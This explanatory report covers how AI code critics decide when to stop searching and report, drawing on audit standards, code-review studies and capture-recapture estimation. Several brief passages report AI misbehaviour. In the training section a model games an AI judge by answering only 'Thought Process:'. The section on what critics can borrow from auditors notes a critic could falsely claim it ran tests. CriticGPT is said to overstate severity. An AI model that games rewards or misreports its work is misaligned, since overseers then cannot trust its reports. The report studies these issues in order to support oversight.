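A critic that follows both rules can honestly give a clean report when no finding passes the reporting threshold and further search would take more effort than its likely findings are worth. It doesn't have to run out of findings, which might never happen, given the endless supply of rare ones in Paina and colleagues' experiment. But the clean report depends on how the critic weighed missed problems, needless objections and search effort, and a reader who weighs them differently could reasonably want a longer search or more comments.

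A clean report of this kind can also leave a high chance that something is wrong. Suppose a critic has 20 suspicions, each with a 3% chance of being a bug that would waste an hour. Each is far below the 21% threshold. Raising them all would save 36 minutes on average but take about 294 minutes in checking and false alarms, so the critic should keep quiet. Yet if the suspicions are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one is right.

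A developer deciding which comments to read doesn't need the 20 suspicions, but someone deciding whether to release the code needs to know there is a 46% chance that an important problem remains. A clean report should therefore include the critic's estimate of that chance. If a merge gate is set to weigh a bad release ten times as heavily as a delay, it should hold this change, even though the critic has no single comment worth making. The next step might be more tests or a review by someone who knows the code.

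### Guessed costs and rare disasters

Nobody knows exactly how much harm a missed bug would have done, and Trębacz and colleagues call their own choice of balance an "opinionated guess". A rough guess is still enough for many findings. If the bug in the earlier example might waste anywhere from half an hour to two hours, the threshold lies between 12% and 38%. Anywhere in that range, the critic should raise a finding that is 50% likely to be right and hold back one that is 5% likely. The guess matters only for findings whose likelihood falls between 12% and 38%. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) recommends that researchers who compare AI reviewers decide in advance how much weight to give missed faults and what share of patches they expect to be faulty, so that they can't see the results and then choose weights that favour a particular reviewer.

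Rare disasters are harder to handle because the formula sets such a low bar for raising them. If a fault would waste 100,000 minutes of work, the critic should raise it at any probability above 0.015%. A critic could then fill every review with far-fetched catastrophes that all pass the test. The reviewers in Kudum and colleagues' experiment changed their estimates by ten points or more when asked the same thing twice, so a critic's claim that something is 0.1% likely rather than 0.01% likely means very little. CriticGPT also sometimes overstated how severe a problem was. Overstating severity lowers the threshold, which makes an objection easier to justify, just as overstating its probability does.

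One remedy is to cap the harm that a critic may assume a fault would cause, but this would also silence some warnings of real disasters. It seems better to make the critic investigate first. An unlikely catastrophe justifies a lot of machine time under the search stopping rule, and by then the critic will often have either a concrete way to trigger the fault or a good reason to drop it. If it has neither and the potential harm really is that great, the warning should go to someone whose job is to deal with such risks, not to every developer.

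### Each comment competes with the others

The formula treats each finding separately, but readers have limited attention. Suppose a review already contains comments that should save 100 minutes, and one more comment makes the reader 5% less likely to act on them. The extra comment reduces the expected saving by 5 minutes, which we add to V + F in the formula. This raises the threshold for an hour-long bug from 21% to 29%.

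Good measurements of this effect come from medicine rather than code review. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied about 1.3 million automated reminders to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017). Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

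If an extra code comment reduced attention to the others by 30%, the threshold in the example would rise to 64%. But Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians who happened to receive different numbers of reminders, so the reminders may not have caused the whole difference. Clinicians who received more drug alerts also accepted more of the other reminders, which we wouldn't expect if they were simply overloaded. An earlier review of many studies had found no link between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. The 30% figure is too uncertain to use in the formula, but it is a reason to measure dilution in code review.

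### Who pays for a miss

The author of a code change spends time checking a comment, but the bug may harm other people. Suppose a fault in the refund code would take its author 6 minutes to repair and use up another 54 minutes of customers' time. The critic needs to be 94% sure before it comments if only the author's time counts, but only 21% sure if everyone's does. A critic tuned to please authors will therefore raise too few of the faults that hurt other people, and measures such as positive reactions to comments will not reveal this.

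Someone who runs a critic on other people's software may get credit for each bug it finds, while the maintainers do all the checking. That person has an incentive to set the threshold for reporting a bug too low.

So whoever is responsible for the work as a whole should decide how much missed problems and needless objections each matter, and the answer can differ between parts of the work. Trębacz said in her talk that different packages carry different risks and need different levels of scrutiny. OpenAI lets its customers put review instructions in a project's folders, and the reviewer follows the instructions closest to each changed file. A shop could ask for more sensitive review of its payment code than of its marketing pages. It could even tell the reviewer to treat spelling mistakes in its documentation as high priority, if the people who read it matter enough to the shop.

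### Critics that train models

More false alarms are acceptable when a critic scores another model's answers during training, because no person has to read its objections. Trębacz and colleagues add that such a critic may have extra information about the task, so it needs to guess less about what the author intended.

Research on training supports some tilt in this direction. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of mistakes by the programs and models that supply training rewards. If the mistakes are random, the strength of the learning signal is roughly

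J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate.

By this measure, the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful. In an experiment with J = 0.3, however, the trained model scored lower when most of the mistakes were false acceptances (14.6) than when most were false rejections (16.0). It scored 20.8 when there were no mistakes.

False acceptances do much more harm when the model being trained can learn to cause them. One AI judge tended to approve answers that opened with a phrase typical of careful reasoning. A model trained against it answered "Thought Process:" and nothing else 94% of the time. A false rejection gives the model no such trick to exploit, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard against an over-sensitive critic may become overly cautious or stilted.

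The case for sensitivity has limits. A critic that rejects everything has a false rejection rate of 100% and a J of zero, so the model learns nothing from it. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both kinds of mistake in training runs on code and found that neither was consistently worse. The best reward was 0.896 with 50% false rejections and 5% false acceptances, and 0.878 with those rates swapped. When the lower rate was 15% instead of 5%, the order reversed, with rewards of 0.860 and 0.886. Most settings had only one run, so differences this small could be chance. The safest conclusion is that developers should worry most about false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger.

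### Critics that look for security flaws

Security screening also justifies a low threshold, because a missed flaw can do serious damage and a machine can often do the checking. The potential damage is why Pereira and colleagues recommend their noisier reviewer for security audits and risky rewrites.

The US defence research agency DARPA built a similar judgement into its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which AI systems found and repaired flaws in open-source software. According to the contest's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the organisers multiplied a team's points on each task by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r was the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team lost only about 6% of its points if half its submissions were wrong, but 66% if nine in ten were.

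Suppose a team has made ten accurate and ten inaccurate submissions, and each accurate one is worth the same number of points. Under this formula, another submission is worth making if it has at least an 11% chance of being accurate. For a team with no mistakes so far, the threshold is close to zero.

Such low thresholds made sense because a reported flaw counted only if the team supplied an input that reliably crashed the program, and a computer could test this. The organisers still penalised inaccurate submissions because they wanted the scores to reflect the tools' value to open-source maintainers. Without the automatic test, maintainers would have had to sort the real flaws from the false ones.

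A product can investigate many possible problems but report only a few. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn't Include SAST* describes a tool that tries to confirm the problems it rates most likely to be real in an isolated environment before reporting them. The tool can pursue many doubtful leads because machine time is cheap and people see mainly the leads that passed its checks.

For an automatic merge gate, the format of the answer matters as well as the threshold. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* recommends asking for only a verdict if a program will use only the decision, because asking for an explanation and a fix causes more false rejections. A developer may prefer the longer answer because it gives them something to check. Asking twice before blocking a change may also be worthwhile. Of 167 rejections of supposedly correct programs, 28 became acceptances when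 the critics judged the programs again.

### Ranked lists and severity labels

A critic could avoid some of these choices by listing every finding in order of importance and letting each reader decide where to stop. A developer in a hurry might read only the top three findings, while a security team reads fifty. Severity labels serve the same purpose, and they also let a merge gate act only on the serious findings.

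A critic should order its objections by expected net benefit, not by probability alone. Sorting by probability would put a definite spelling mistake above a 25% chance of an hour-long bug. Under the time estimates used earlier, raising the possible bug saves a net 2.5 minutes on average, while raising a spelling mistake whose correction saves 2 minutes loses a net 3.

Lists and labels work only if the critic can judge severity, which CriticGPT did poorly. People also disagree about what counts as a nitpick, as CriticGPT's contractors did, so a label that suits one team may mislead another. Evidence from hospitals is also limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* discusses systems that sort alerts into tiers and systems that learn which alerts to suppress, but both have proved workable only in single-site studies.

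A long list also makes more work for readers. They have to look at each item before they can skip it, and some will feel obliged to answer every one, as the Linux developers did when a maintainer required it. If the critic collapses the minor findings and shows only how many there are, readers avoid most of this work. The critic then needs a threshold for what to collapse, but setting it wrong does less harm, because a reader who doubts the clean report can still open the list.

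## How do auditors and human code reviewers decide they are done?

Financial auditors also have to stop before they have found every error. A large company may record millions of transactions a year, some of them wrongly, and its auditors have a few months to check them. They still sign an opinion that investors rely on. Auditors must follow detailed standards before they sign, whereas most code reviewers work from a few pages of guidance or from habit.

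### Deciding beforehand which errors matter

Before auditors start looking for errors, they decide how large an error would have to be to matter, an amount they call materiality. Under *ISA (NZ) 320 Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2011), the New Zealand External Reporting Board's version of the international standard, an error or omission is material if it could reasonably influence the economic decisions people make from the accounts, alone or together with other errors. The auditor considers the needs of those readers as a group, and may assume they know something about business and read with reasonable care.

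XRB gives 5% of pre-tax profit as a figure that an auditor might choose for a manufacturer, and 1% of revenue or expenses for a non-profit organisation. Suppose a manufacturer makes a profit of $10 million. Its auditor might set these three amounts:

| Amount | Value | How the auditor uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality | $500,000 (5% of profit) | Errors that add up to this much would matter to readers |
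| Performance materiality | $375,000 (75% of materiality) | The auditor plans the search around this lower limit |
| Clearly trivial | $25,000 (5% of materiality) | The auditor does not keep track of smaller errors |

These percentages are common practice, not rules. The standards leave them to the auditor's judgement.

Auditors use performance materiality because small errors can add up, as the critic's 20 unlikely suspicions did in the earlier example. Aggregation risk is their term for the chance that the errors they missed and the errors the company left uncorrected together exceed materiality. The auditor in the example searches as if the limit were $375,000, which leaves a $125,000 margin for errors that nobody finds.

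According to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, "clearly trivial" matters are of a wholly smaller order of magnitude than material ones, so the term doesn't just mean "not material". In the example, materiality is $500,000, and it would take 20 errors of $25,000, all in the same direction, to reach it. Auditors list errors between $25,000 and $500,000, even though none of them would usually matter alone.

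The auditor then uses that list to decide whether to search further. *ISA (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)*, issued by Britain's Financial Reporting Council, requires auditors to reconsider their plan if the total approaches materiality, or if the errors they have found suggest there are others. Suppose the auditor has found errors of $180,000, $150,000 and $120,000, all inflating profit. They total $450,000, so $50,000 of undiscovered errors would make the accounts materially wrong. If the company corrects the two largest, the uncorrected total falls to $120,000. But the auditor still has to ask how the errors arose, because a faulty procedure that caused three errors may have caused more.

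An AI critic could use its findings in the same way. If it finds that the shop's refund code sets no upper limit, it has a reason to check the gift-card code for the same omission before it stops.

Materiality can also change during an audit. If the company's profit turns out to be $6 million, 5% of it is only $300,000, and the auditor has to consider whether the checks so far were thorough enough. A small error can also be material because of its nature, such as a concealed payment to a director's relative. Auditors can set lower thresholds for items that readers especially care about, including dealings with related parties. But XRB accepts that it is not practicable to design checks that detect every error that would be material only because of its nature.

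### Enough evidence to sign

An auditor may sign the audit report once they have "sufficient appropriate" evidence. "Sufficient" refers to the amount of evidence, and "appropriate" to its relevance and reliability. A bank's letter confirming a balance is better evidence than a manager's word, and ten more managers saying the same thing may add little. ISA 200, the international standard on an audit's overall objectives, calls the aim "reasonable assurance", meaning high confidence, but not certainty, that the accounts are free of material misstatement.

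How much evidence is enough depends on how likely the accounts were to be wrong in the first place. Auditors often write this as

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk,

where detection risk is the chance that the audit misses a material misstatement that exists. Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. If the accounts have a 40% chance of being materially wrong before the audit, the auditor can miss at most 12.5% of such misstatements. If the chance is 10%, missing half of them would meet the same target. The standards don't require auditors to put numbers on these risks, and many auditors simply grade them as high or low.

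With a 5% audit risk, more than 5% of clean opinions can be wrong. Among 100 companies in the first case, five would have misstated accounts that the auditor passed and 60 would have sound ones. If the auditor raises no false alarms, five of the 65 clean opinions, or about 8%, would be wrong. A developer who reads a critic's clean report needs to know the share of clean reports that are wrong.

Auditors check many items by sampling, and ISA 530 requires them to estimate the error in the whole set from the errors in the sample. If an auditor checks a representative $1 million out of $10 million of invoices and finds them overstated by $20,000, the simplest estimate for the whole set is $200,000. The $20,000 error is below the trivial amount, but the $200,000 estimate is 40% of materiality.

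Auditors also need larger samples to catch rarer failures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors question AI researchers to check whether they understand the work AI has done for them. If a quarter of projects would fail, nine random audits would have a 90% chance of catching at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it would take 45 audits to have the same chance. These figures assume that failures are independent and that every audit of a failing project detects the failure.

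ISA 330 requires auditors to weigh all the relevant evidence at the end of an audit, including any that contradicts the accounts. If there isn't enough evidence about something material, the auditor must try to get more, and an auditor who can't must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. An auditor who runs out of time without enough evidence therefore can't give a clean opinion. This rule is stricter than that of a merge gate that treats a timed-out review as a completed one.

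### "Nothing has come to our attention"

Companies can also pay for a review, which is cheaper than an audit but gives only limited assurance. ISRE 2400 covers reviews of financial statements, and ISRE 2410 covers reviews of interim figures by a company's own auditor. The reviewer mostly questions managers and looks for figures that don't fit, such as a profit margin that has doubled since last year. If something suggests a material misstatement, the reviewer has to investigate it, but a review doesn't normally include the detailed testing of records that an audit requires.

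An auditor states that the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects, while a reviewer states only that nothing has come to their attention that causes them to believe otherwise. The reviewer's statement can be accurate even when the accounts are badly wrong, if questions and comparisons would not reveal the error.

An audit and a review use the same threshold for what is material, because that threshold depends on readers' needs and not on how hard anyone looked, but they have different rules for when to stop looking. This is a good model for AI critics. A quick check and a thorough one could use the same definition of an important problem, and the wording of a clean report could show which check the critic did.

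### Auditors who stopped too soon

Detailed standards do not ensure that auditors follow them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors of companies listed in the United States, inspects some of their audits each year. In 39% of the audits that it inspected in 2024, its staff concluded that the auditor had signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. That was down from 46% in 2023. The 2024 rate for the four largest firms was 20%.

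These figures overstate the problem in one respect, because inspectors choose many audits for being risky and concentrate on the hardest parts. An audit with too little evidence may still have reached the right answer, so the figures don't measure the share of clean opinions that were wrong. They do show that experienced professionals often think they have done enough when the inspector disagrees, even though they know an inspector may read their files.

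### Approving code that is good enough

Google's published standard is that its code reviewers should approve a change once it definitely improves the overall health of the code, even if it isn't perfect and some nits remain. Google reasons that perfect code doesn't exist, and that a reviewer who insists on it will block good changes.

An auditor compares accounts with a fixed limit, but a reviewer at Google compares the code after a change with the code before it. The reviewer would approve a change that corrected the exchange rate in the online shop's refunds, even if the shop still paid some customers twice. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether to accept a change, but approval gives little indication of how many faults are left.

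Google also asks reviewers to read every line assigned to them. A reviewer who has read only some of the files should note in a comment which ones. The author can then find another reviewer for the rest, instead of assuming that one approval covers everything.

Older methods had stricter conditions for finishing. Kamalı and colleagues trace them to Michael Fagan, who introduced formal inspections at IBM in 1976. A trained moderator led a small team through preparation, a meeting, corrections and a follow-up. The team worked from written checklists, and work could not pass until someone had verified every correction. Fagan reported that inspections could catch up to 80% of errors before testing.

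Fagan also gave a rule for when to inspect again. If the corrections changed more than 5% of the material, or more than 50 lines of a 1,000-line program, the team had to repeat the whole inspection. Below that, the moderator could choose to check the corrections alone. The rule accounts for the new faults that corrections introduce, as happened when AI reviewers rewrote working programs in Xiang and colleagues' experiment.

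Neither condition includes an estimate of how many faults the inspectors missed. Researchers later proposed estimating this number from the overlap between inspectors' findings, but Kläs, Nakao and colleagues (2008) noted in *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* that the method needs at least four inspectors.

Formal inspections fell out of favour partly because they required meetings. One study found that reviewers discovered most defects while preparing alone, and another found no significant difference in detection with and without a meeting. Open-source projects then showed that people could review by email, with a maintainer judging when a change was ready. Most written conditions for finishing disappeared along with the meetings, although the evidence against meetings gave no reason to stop checking every correction.

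### What reviewers say is enough

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. They asked what most often convinces reviewers that they have checked a change enough to approve it, and what reviewers do when one part is probably fine but they can't verify it in the time available. Each practitioner answered separately for changes written by people and by AI.

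| Answer | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough to approve** | | |
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| I can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| The explanation is convincing | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| **When one part remains uncertain** | | |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
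| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Block the change until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Reviewers were more likely to run or inspect the tests when AI had written the change (65.0% against 52.1%), yet they were less willing to treat passing tests as a reason to approve. These answers are consistent because an AI that misunderstands a requirement may repeat the mistake in its test, which will then pass. A critic's clean report should rest on more than the tests that came with the change.

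About one in five reviewers would approve a human-written change despite a doubt and record that doubt, which is useful only if someone later reads the note. Auditors have no equivalent option for a material item.

These answers describe what people believe they do. Reviewers who say they would block an uncertain change may approve it at the end of the week with ten more changes waiting.

### Approvals with no comments

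Records from real projects suggest much less scrutiny. Doğan and Tüzün (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy of code review smells*, examined 226,292 merged changes in eight open-source projects and found that about 35% had no reviewer other than the author. The share ranged from 4% at Qt, a toolkit for building applications, to 60% at the office suite LibreOffice. Qt's guidelines tell developers not to approve their own changes, while LibreOffice lets its core developers do so. The projects differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that a clear rule can make a large difference.

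Even when someone else approves a change, they often leave no comment. Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024), in *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, found that 64.7% of pull requests in five large projects had reviews without comments. "LGTM" stands for "looks good to me", and an LGTM smell is a sign that the reviewer approved the change without examining it properly. These smells were 3.5 times as common in reviews without comments as in reviews with them. Pull request authors also made more changes after approval when the review had no comments, so the approved version was often not the one that went into the project.

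Graphite's *PRs merged after minimal review* reports that 65% of merged changes got a "quick stamp". In 19% of all merged changes, the written review had fewer than three words. Graphite sells code-review software, so it has an interest in showing that reviews are poor, but its figure is close to the one from the open-source projects.

A code review without comments doesn't show whether the reviewer was careful. Doğan and Tüzün had planned to count superficial approvals but gave up after interviewing developers. One developer explained that he sometimes finds nothing wrong and approves at once, which their definition would count as careless.

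Comments can also give a false impression of scrutiny. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* examined 2,870 changes that touched coding agents' instruction files. In 33% of them, reviewers commented on other parts of the change but not on the instruction file. Of the human comments on the file, 18.9% were bare approvals, while 39.5% of AI reviewers' comments summarised the change without judging it. A long summary gives the author no more reason than "LGTM" to think the file is sound, though it may look like more work.

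Studies disagree about how often changes written by AI agents are reviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 such changes and found that 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from other agents. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for human-written changes. Part of the gap may exist because they averaged the rates of individual projects, to keep a few huge projects from dominating. Projects also seem to have become more careful over time. However, Agarwal and colleagues measured only whether a review took place, not its quality.

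The evidence that superficial approval does harm is mixed. Gön and colleagues found no significant difference in how often developers had to reopen the related issues. *Do code reviews lead to fewer code smells?* (2024) found little or no correlation between poor reviewing habits and code smells, which are signs of bad design. But Doğan and Tüzün cite research on three open-source projects in which changes with little review participation were more likely to have defects after release.

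One explanation for the mixed results is that reviewers approve simple changes quickly and read dangerous-looking ones carefully. Quick approvals would then do little damage on average, because most of those changes were sound anyway. This is a reasonable way to use limited time, provided reviewers can tell which changes are dangerous. Very large changes may be an exception. In five of Doğan and Tüzün's eight projects, long exchanges between author and reviewer became more common as changes grew, then less common for changes over 1,000 lines. Doğan and Tüzün suggest that reviewers may find it harder to spot problems in changes that big.

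### Why people stop looking

Psychologists have studied how people decide they have gathered enough information. Browne and Pitts used four stopping rules from earlier research to study how systems analysts question clients about what a new program should do. People may stop when they have covered every item on a mental list, when their picture of the situation stops changing, when the latest piece of information adds little, or when the total feels like enough.

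Each of these rules can fail. A list doesn't help with a fault that isn't on it. A searcher's picture can stop changing because it is right or because they keep looking in the same places, as happens when a critic and a writer settle on a text that is still wrong. The feeling of having seen enough depends on the person and tends to come sooner when time is short. In surveys, some auditors admit to signing off steps they hadn't completed. The practice is common enough to have a name, "premature sign-off", and tight time budgets are one of the usual explanations.

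Searchers miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they stop sooner. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, they also took less time to decide that an image contained none. After many images without a tool, a quick "no" has nearly always been right, so people learn to give it sooner.

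A "no" answer was more likely to be right when tools were rare, even though the searchers were much worse at finding them. If we ignore false alarms, about 6.5% of "no" answers were wrong when tools were common, but only 0.3% when they were rare. Someone who checked only how often clean reports were wrong would conclude that the searchers had improved.

Code reviewers may face the same problem as the code they receive gets better. If serious faults become rare, reviewers will usually be right to approve quickly, and they may miss a larger share of the faults that remain. An AI critic that starts each review afresh doesn't remember a long run of sound changes, so it may avoid this cause of early stopping. It could still learn a similar habit if it is trained mostly on sound work.

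Finding one fault can also make people less likely to find the next. Radiologists who spot one abnormality in a scan are more likely to miss a second, an effect they call "satisfaction of search." A code reviewer who has found a serious bug may similarly feel that they have done enough. Audit standards instead require auditors to treat the first error as a reason to suspect more.

### What an AI critic can borrow

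An AI critic can copy much of the auditors' procedure. The person responsible for the work can decide what counts as an important problem before the critic starts, because severity is easy to adjust afterwards. A critic may exaggerate a finding's severity, as CriticGPT sometimes did, and a developer with a deadline may dismiss the same finding as a nitpick.

Auditors also keep records that let someone else check their conclusion. AUASB's Australian version of the standard on errors requires them to record the amount below which they treated errors as trivial, every larger error they found and whether the company corrected it, and the basis for their conclusion about any left uncorrected. A critic could keep the same kind of record and note the exact version it reviewed, so that nobody mistakes its report for approval of later changes.

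In the clean report on the refund code, the critic might state that it looked for faults that could lose money or expose customers' data, read the whole refund module, ran its tests, and held back four nitpicks. It would also state that it did not simulate slow replies from the bank. The developer would then know that nobody had checked whether a slow reply could cause a double payment, and could decide whether to test for that before releasing the code.

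Such a record is useful only if it is accurate. An auditor can sign off a step that never took place, and a critic can write that it ran tests when it didn't. The software that runs the critic can log which files the critic opened and which commands it executed, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the critic's account. The developer still can't tell from the log whether the critic understood what it read.

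*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes audits of AI researchers with a separate outcome for projects that are not fully examined, which is also worth copying. An auditor can look at a project and decide against a full audit, but must then write a "screening report" that gives the reasons. The report contains no judgement of the project, so nobody can present it as a pass. A critic that skims a low-risk change could issue the same kind of report.

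An AI critic can't share the auditor's personal stake in being right, because it has no licence or savings to lose. An auditor who signs carelessly can lose a licence, and the firm can face fines and lawsuits. The same proposal cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less blindly on automated advice. The critic's vendor could accept some liability by contract, but that would affect the critic's behaviour only by changing how the vendor built and tested it.

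Code reviewers also care about ownership. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents chose unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. No other reason differed clearly between the two. Respondents were also about twice as likely to want a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" when AI had written the code, but no more likely to want the name of a person who would maintain it. They apparently wanted someone to accept responsibility, which a name alone would not show.

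When a critic gives a clean report, somebody else has to accept responsibility for relying on it. That person can't assume that having something to lose made the critic careful.

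## Can the number of missed problems be estimated from what was found?

A developer who relies on a clean report would like to know how many important problems the critic missed. Nobody can count those directly, but the findings give some evidence of how many there are. Ecologists use the same kind of evidence to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

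### Two reviewers who overlap

The number of missed problems can be estimated from the overlap between reviewers' findings, a method ecologists call capture-recapture. Software researchers have used it since 1992, treating each reviewer's findings as a catch. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 problems in a program and reviewer B finds 10, including 6 of A's 12. B then seems to find about half of the problems. If B's 10 are half of them, there are 20 in total. The two reviewers have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain.

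In general, if A finds n₁ problems, B finds n₂ and they share m, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m.

This formula tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when there is no overlap. In 1951, Douglas Chapman published a correction:

(n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

In the example this gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19.4 problems in total. The reviewers already know of 16, so about three remain. But the usual formula for the estimate's uncertainty gives a 95% range of 14 to 25, so anywhere from zero to nine could remain.

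Both formulas assume that the reviewers work independently, that everything on their lists is a real problem, and that a given reviewer is equally likely to find any of the problems. They also assume that someone can tell when two findings are about the same problem. AI critics can break all of these assumptions.

### False findings make the remainder look bigger

Suppose four of A's unshared findings and three of B's turn out to be false. That leaves A with eight problems and B with seven, and they still share six. The estimated total falls to 8 × 7 / 6, or 9.3, and the reviewers have found nine of those.

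| Version of the lists | A | B | Shared | Estimated total | Found | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the reviewers wrote them | 12 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Without the seven false findings | 8 | 7 | 6 | 9.3 | 9 | 0.3 |
| As written, but with one match overlooked | 12 | 10 | 5 | 24 | 17 | 7 |

The false findings had lengthened both lists without adding to the overlap, so the program seemed to have more problems left than it did. If false findings never match, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 / (A's precision × B's precision), where precision is the share of findings that are true. If both critics have 70% precision, the estimate roughly doubles. So someone has to check every finding and remove the false ones before using the formula. To estimate only important problems, they have to remove the nitpicks too.

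*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) compares such estimates with a known total. It studies the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Volunteers wanted to shorten the proof by deleting unused parts, so they needed to know where each part was used. The compiled files record this.

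The researchers treated the compiled record as one reviewer and a text search as the other, and compared them on 1,000 randomly chosen files. When looking for places where one file used another's contents, a simple search was right 81.8% of the time, and the estimated total was 1.22 times the true total. A more careful search was right 87.4% of the time, and its estimate was 1.14 times the true total.

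According to the paper, these factors had to be 1/0.818 and 1/0.874 because one of the two lists was also the answer key. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well two imperfect critics would do. With the simple search, the 95% range was 90,654 to 91,930, but the true total was 74,660, which shows how misleading a margin of error can be. The range was narrow because the lists were long, and it didn't account for false matches.

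### Shared blind spots make it look smaller

Now suppose all the findings are true, but the program has ten more problems that neither reviewer would notice. Their lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 20 problems with four remaining, when there are actually 30 with 14 remaining.

The reviewers don't need to be completely blind to a problem for this to happen. Suppose a program has 10 easy problems, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 11 and they share about eight. The estimated total is about 15, so it looks as though they missed one problem when they really missed 16.

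In the bug-hunting experiment by Paina and colleagues, capture-recapture would estimate a total of about 4,600 possible findings from the overlap between two average runs of GPT-5.6 Luna, but ten runs produced 7,472.

Using different models helps only partly. The judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* made many of the same mistakes even though they came from seven model families.

Dividing the work between reviewers causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If A looks only for security flaws and B only for wrong calculations, they will find almost none of the same problems, however few there are. With no overlap in the first example, Chapman's formula would estimate a total of 142 problems. Anthropic's review service assigns different kinds of fault to different agents, so the overlap between those agents would be a poor guide to how many problems they missed.

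Some problems are also in places that no reviewer searched. The volunteers shortening the Lean proof often treated a part as unused if no other file used it. Takamatsu and colleagues found 454,574 such parts, but 96.5% were used within their own file. Comparing several searches of the other files could not have revealed this, because every search would have skipped the part's own file.

### Evidence of a different kind

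Adding a source of evidence that fails for different reasons can reduce shared blind spots. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested this on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The study aimed to estimate how many of the agents' actions were missing from every log.

Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and simultaneously interrupted the programs that forwarded two of the logs. When the estimate used only those two logs, its 95% range contained the true number of actions in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions out of more than 300. When the estimate also used a record of the system's final state, the range contained the true number in 269 runs. The final state doesn't show actions that the agent later undid, but interrupting a log doesn't affect it. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical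 faults, and counting those as failures makes the result 269 of 300.

From this and four earlier studies, Theodoro drew six conditions for trusting such an estimate. The right-hand column adapts them to critics.

| Condition for logs | Equivalent for critics |
|---|---|
| No counter already numbers every action | No complete list of the problems exists |
| Records of the same action can be matched exactly | Someone can reliably tell when two findings are about the same problem |
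| At least two logs list every kind of action one by one, and neither loses whole batches | At least two critics cover all the code and list each fault separately |
| One source is of a different kind | Tests or users' bug reports supplement the critics |
| That source is as likely to show the actions the logs lost as the others | Tests are as likely to catch the bugs critics miss as the bugs they find |
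| The margin of error allows for losses in blocks | The margin allows for critics missing a whole group of related faults |

The estimate can look sound even when a condition fails. In one simulation, the logs lost an additional fifth of the actions that weren't visible in the final state. The share of ranges that contained the true value fell from about 95% to 19%, but the ranges barely widened, so someone has to check how the reviews were set up. For critics, the fifth condition looks especially doubtful. If the specification for the shop's refund code doesn't mention slow banks, the tests and the critic may both miss the double payment.

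Security researchers have begun to apply capture-recapture to AI critics too. Daishiro Hirashima's *VSAT* (2026) uses it to estimate how complete a language model's audit of a web application is. According to Theodoro, it treats each of several audit "lenses" as a catch. If the lenses look for different kinds of flaw, their findings will overlap too little and the estimated number of flaws will be too high. If one model applies them all, its blind spots will make the estimate too low. These errors might cancel out, but the overlap alone can't show whether they do. Theodoro also cites a project by Parit Kansal that used the method with AI judges to estimate the number of labelling errors. The estimated ranges were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

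### More than two reviewers

With several reviewers, an estimator named after the statistician Anne Chao allows some problems to be harder to find than others. Let f₁ be the number of problems that only one reviewer found and f₂ the number that exactly two found. The estimated number still missing is

f₁² / (2 × f₂).

Suppose four critics find 18 problems, of which eight are on only one list and four are on exactly two. The estimate is 8²/(2 × 4), or eight more problems. This is best treated as a minimum, because the program could have any number of problems that are almost impossible to find. The estimate still assumes that the findings are true and the critics are independent. False alarms distort it especially, because they tend to appear on only one list, and the formula squares the number of findings that do. If four of those eight findings are false, the estimate falls from eight to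 two.

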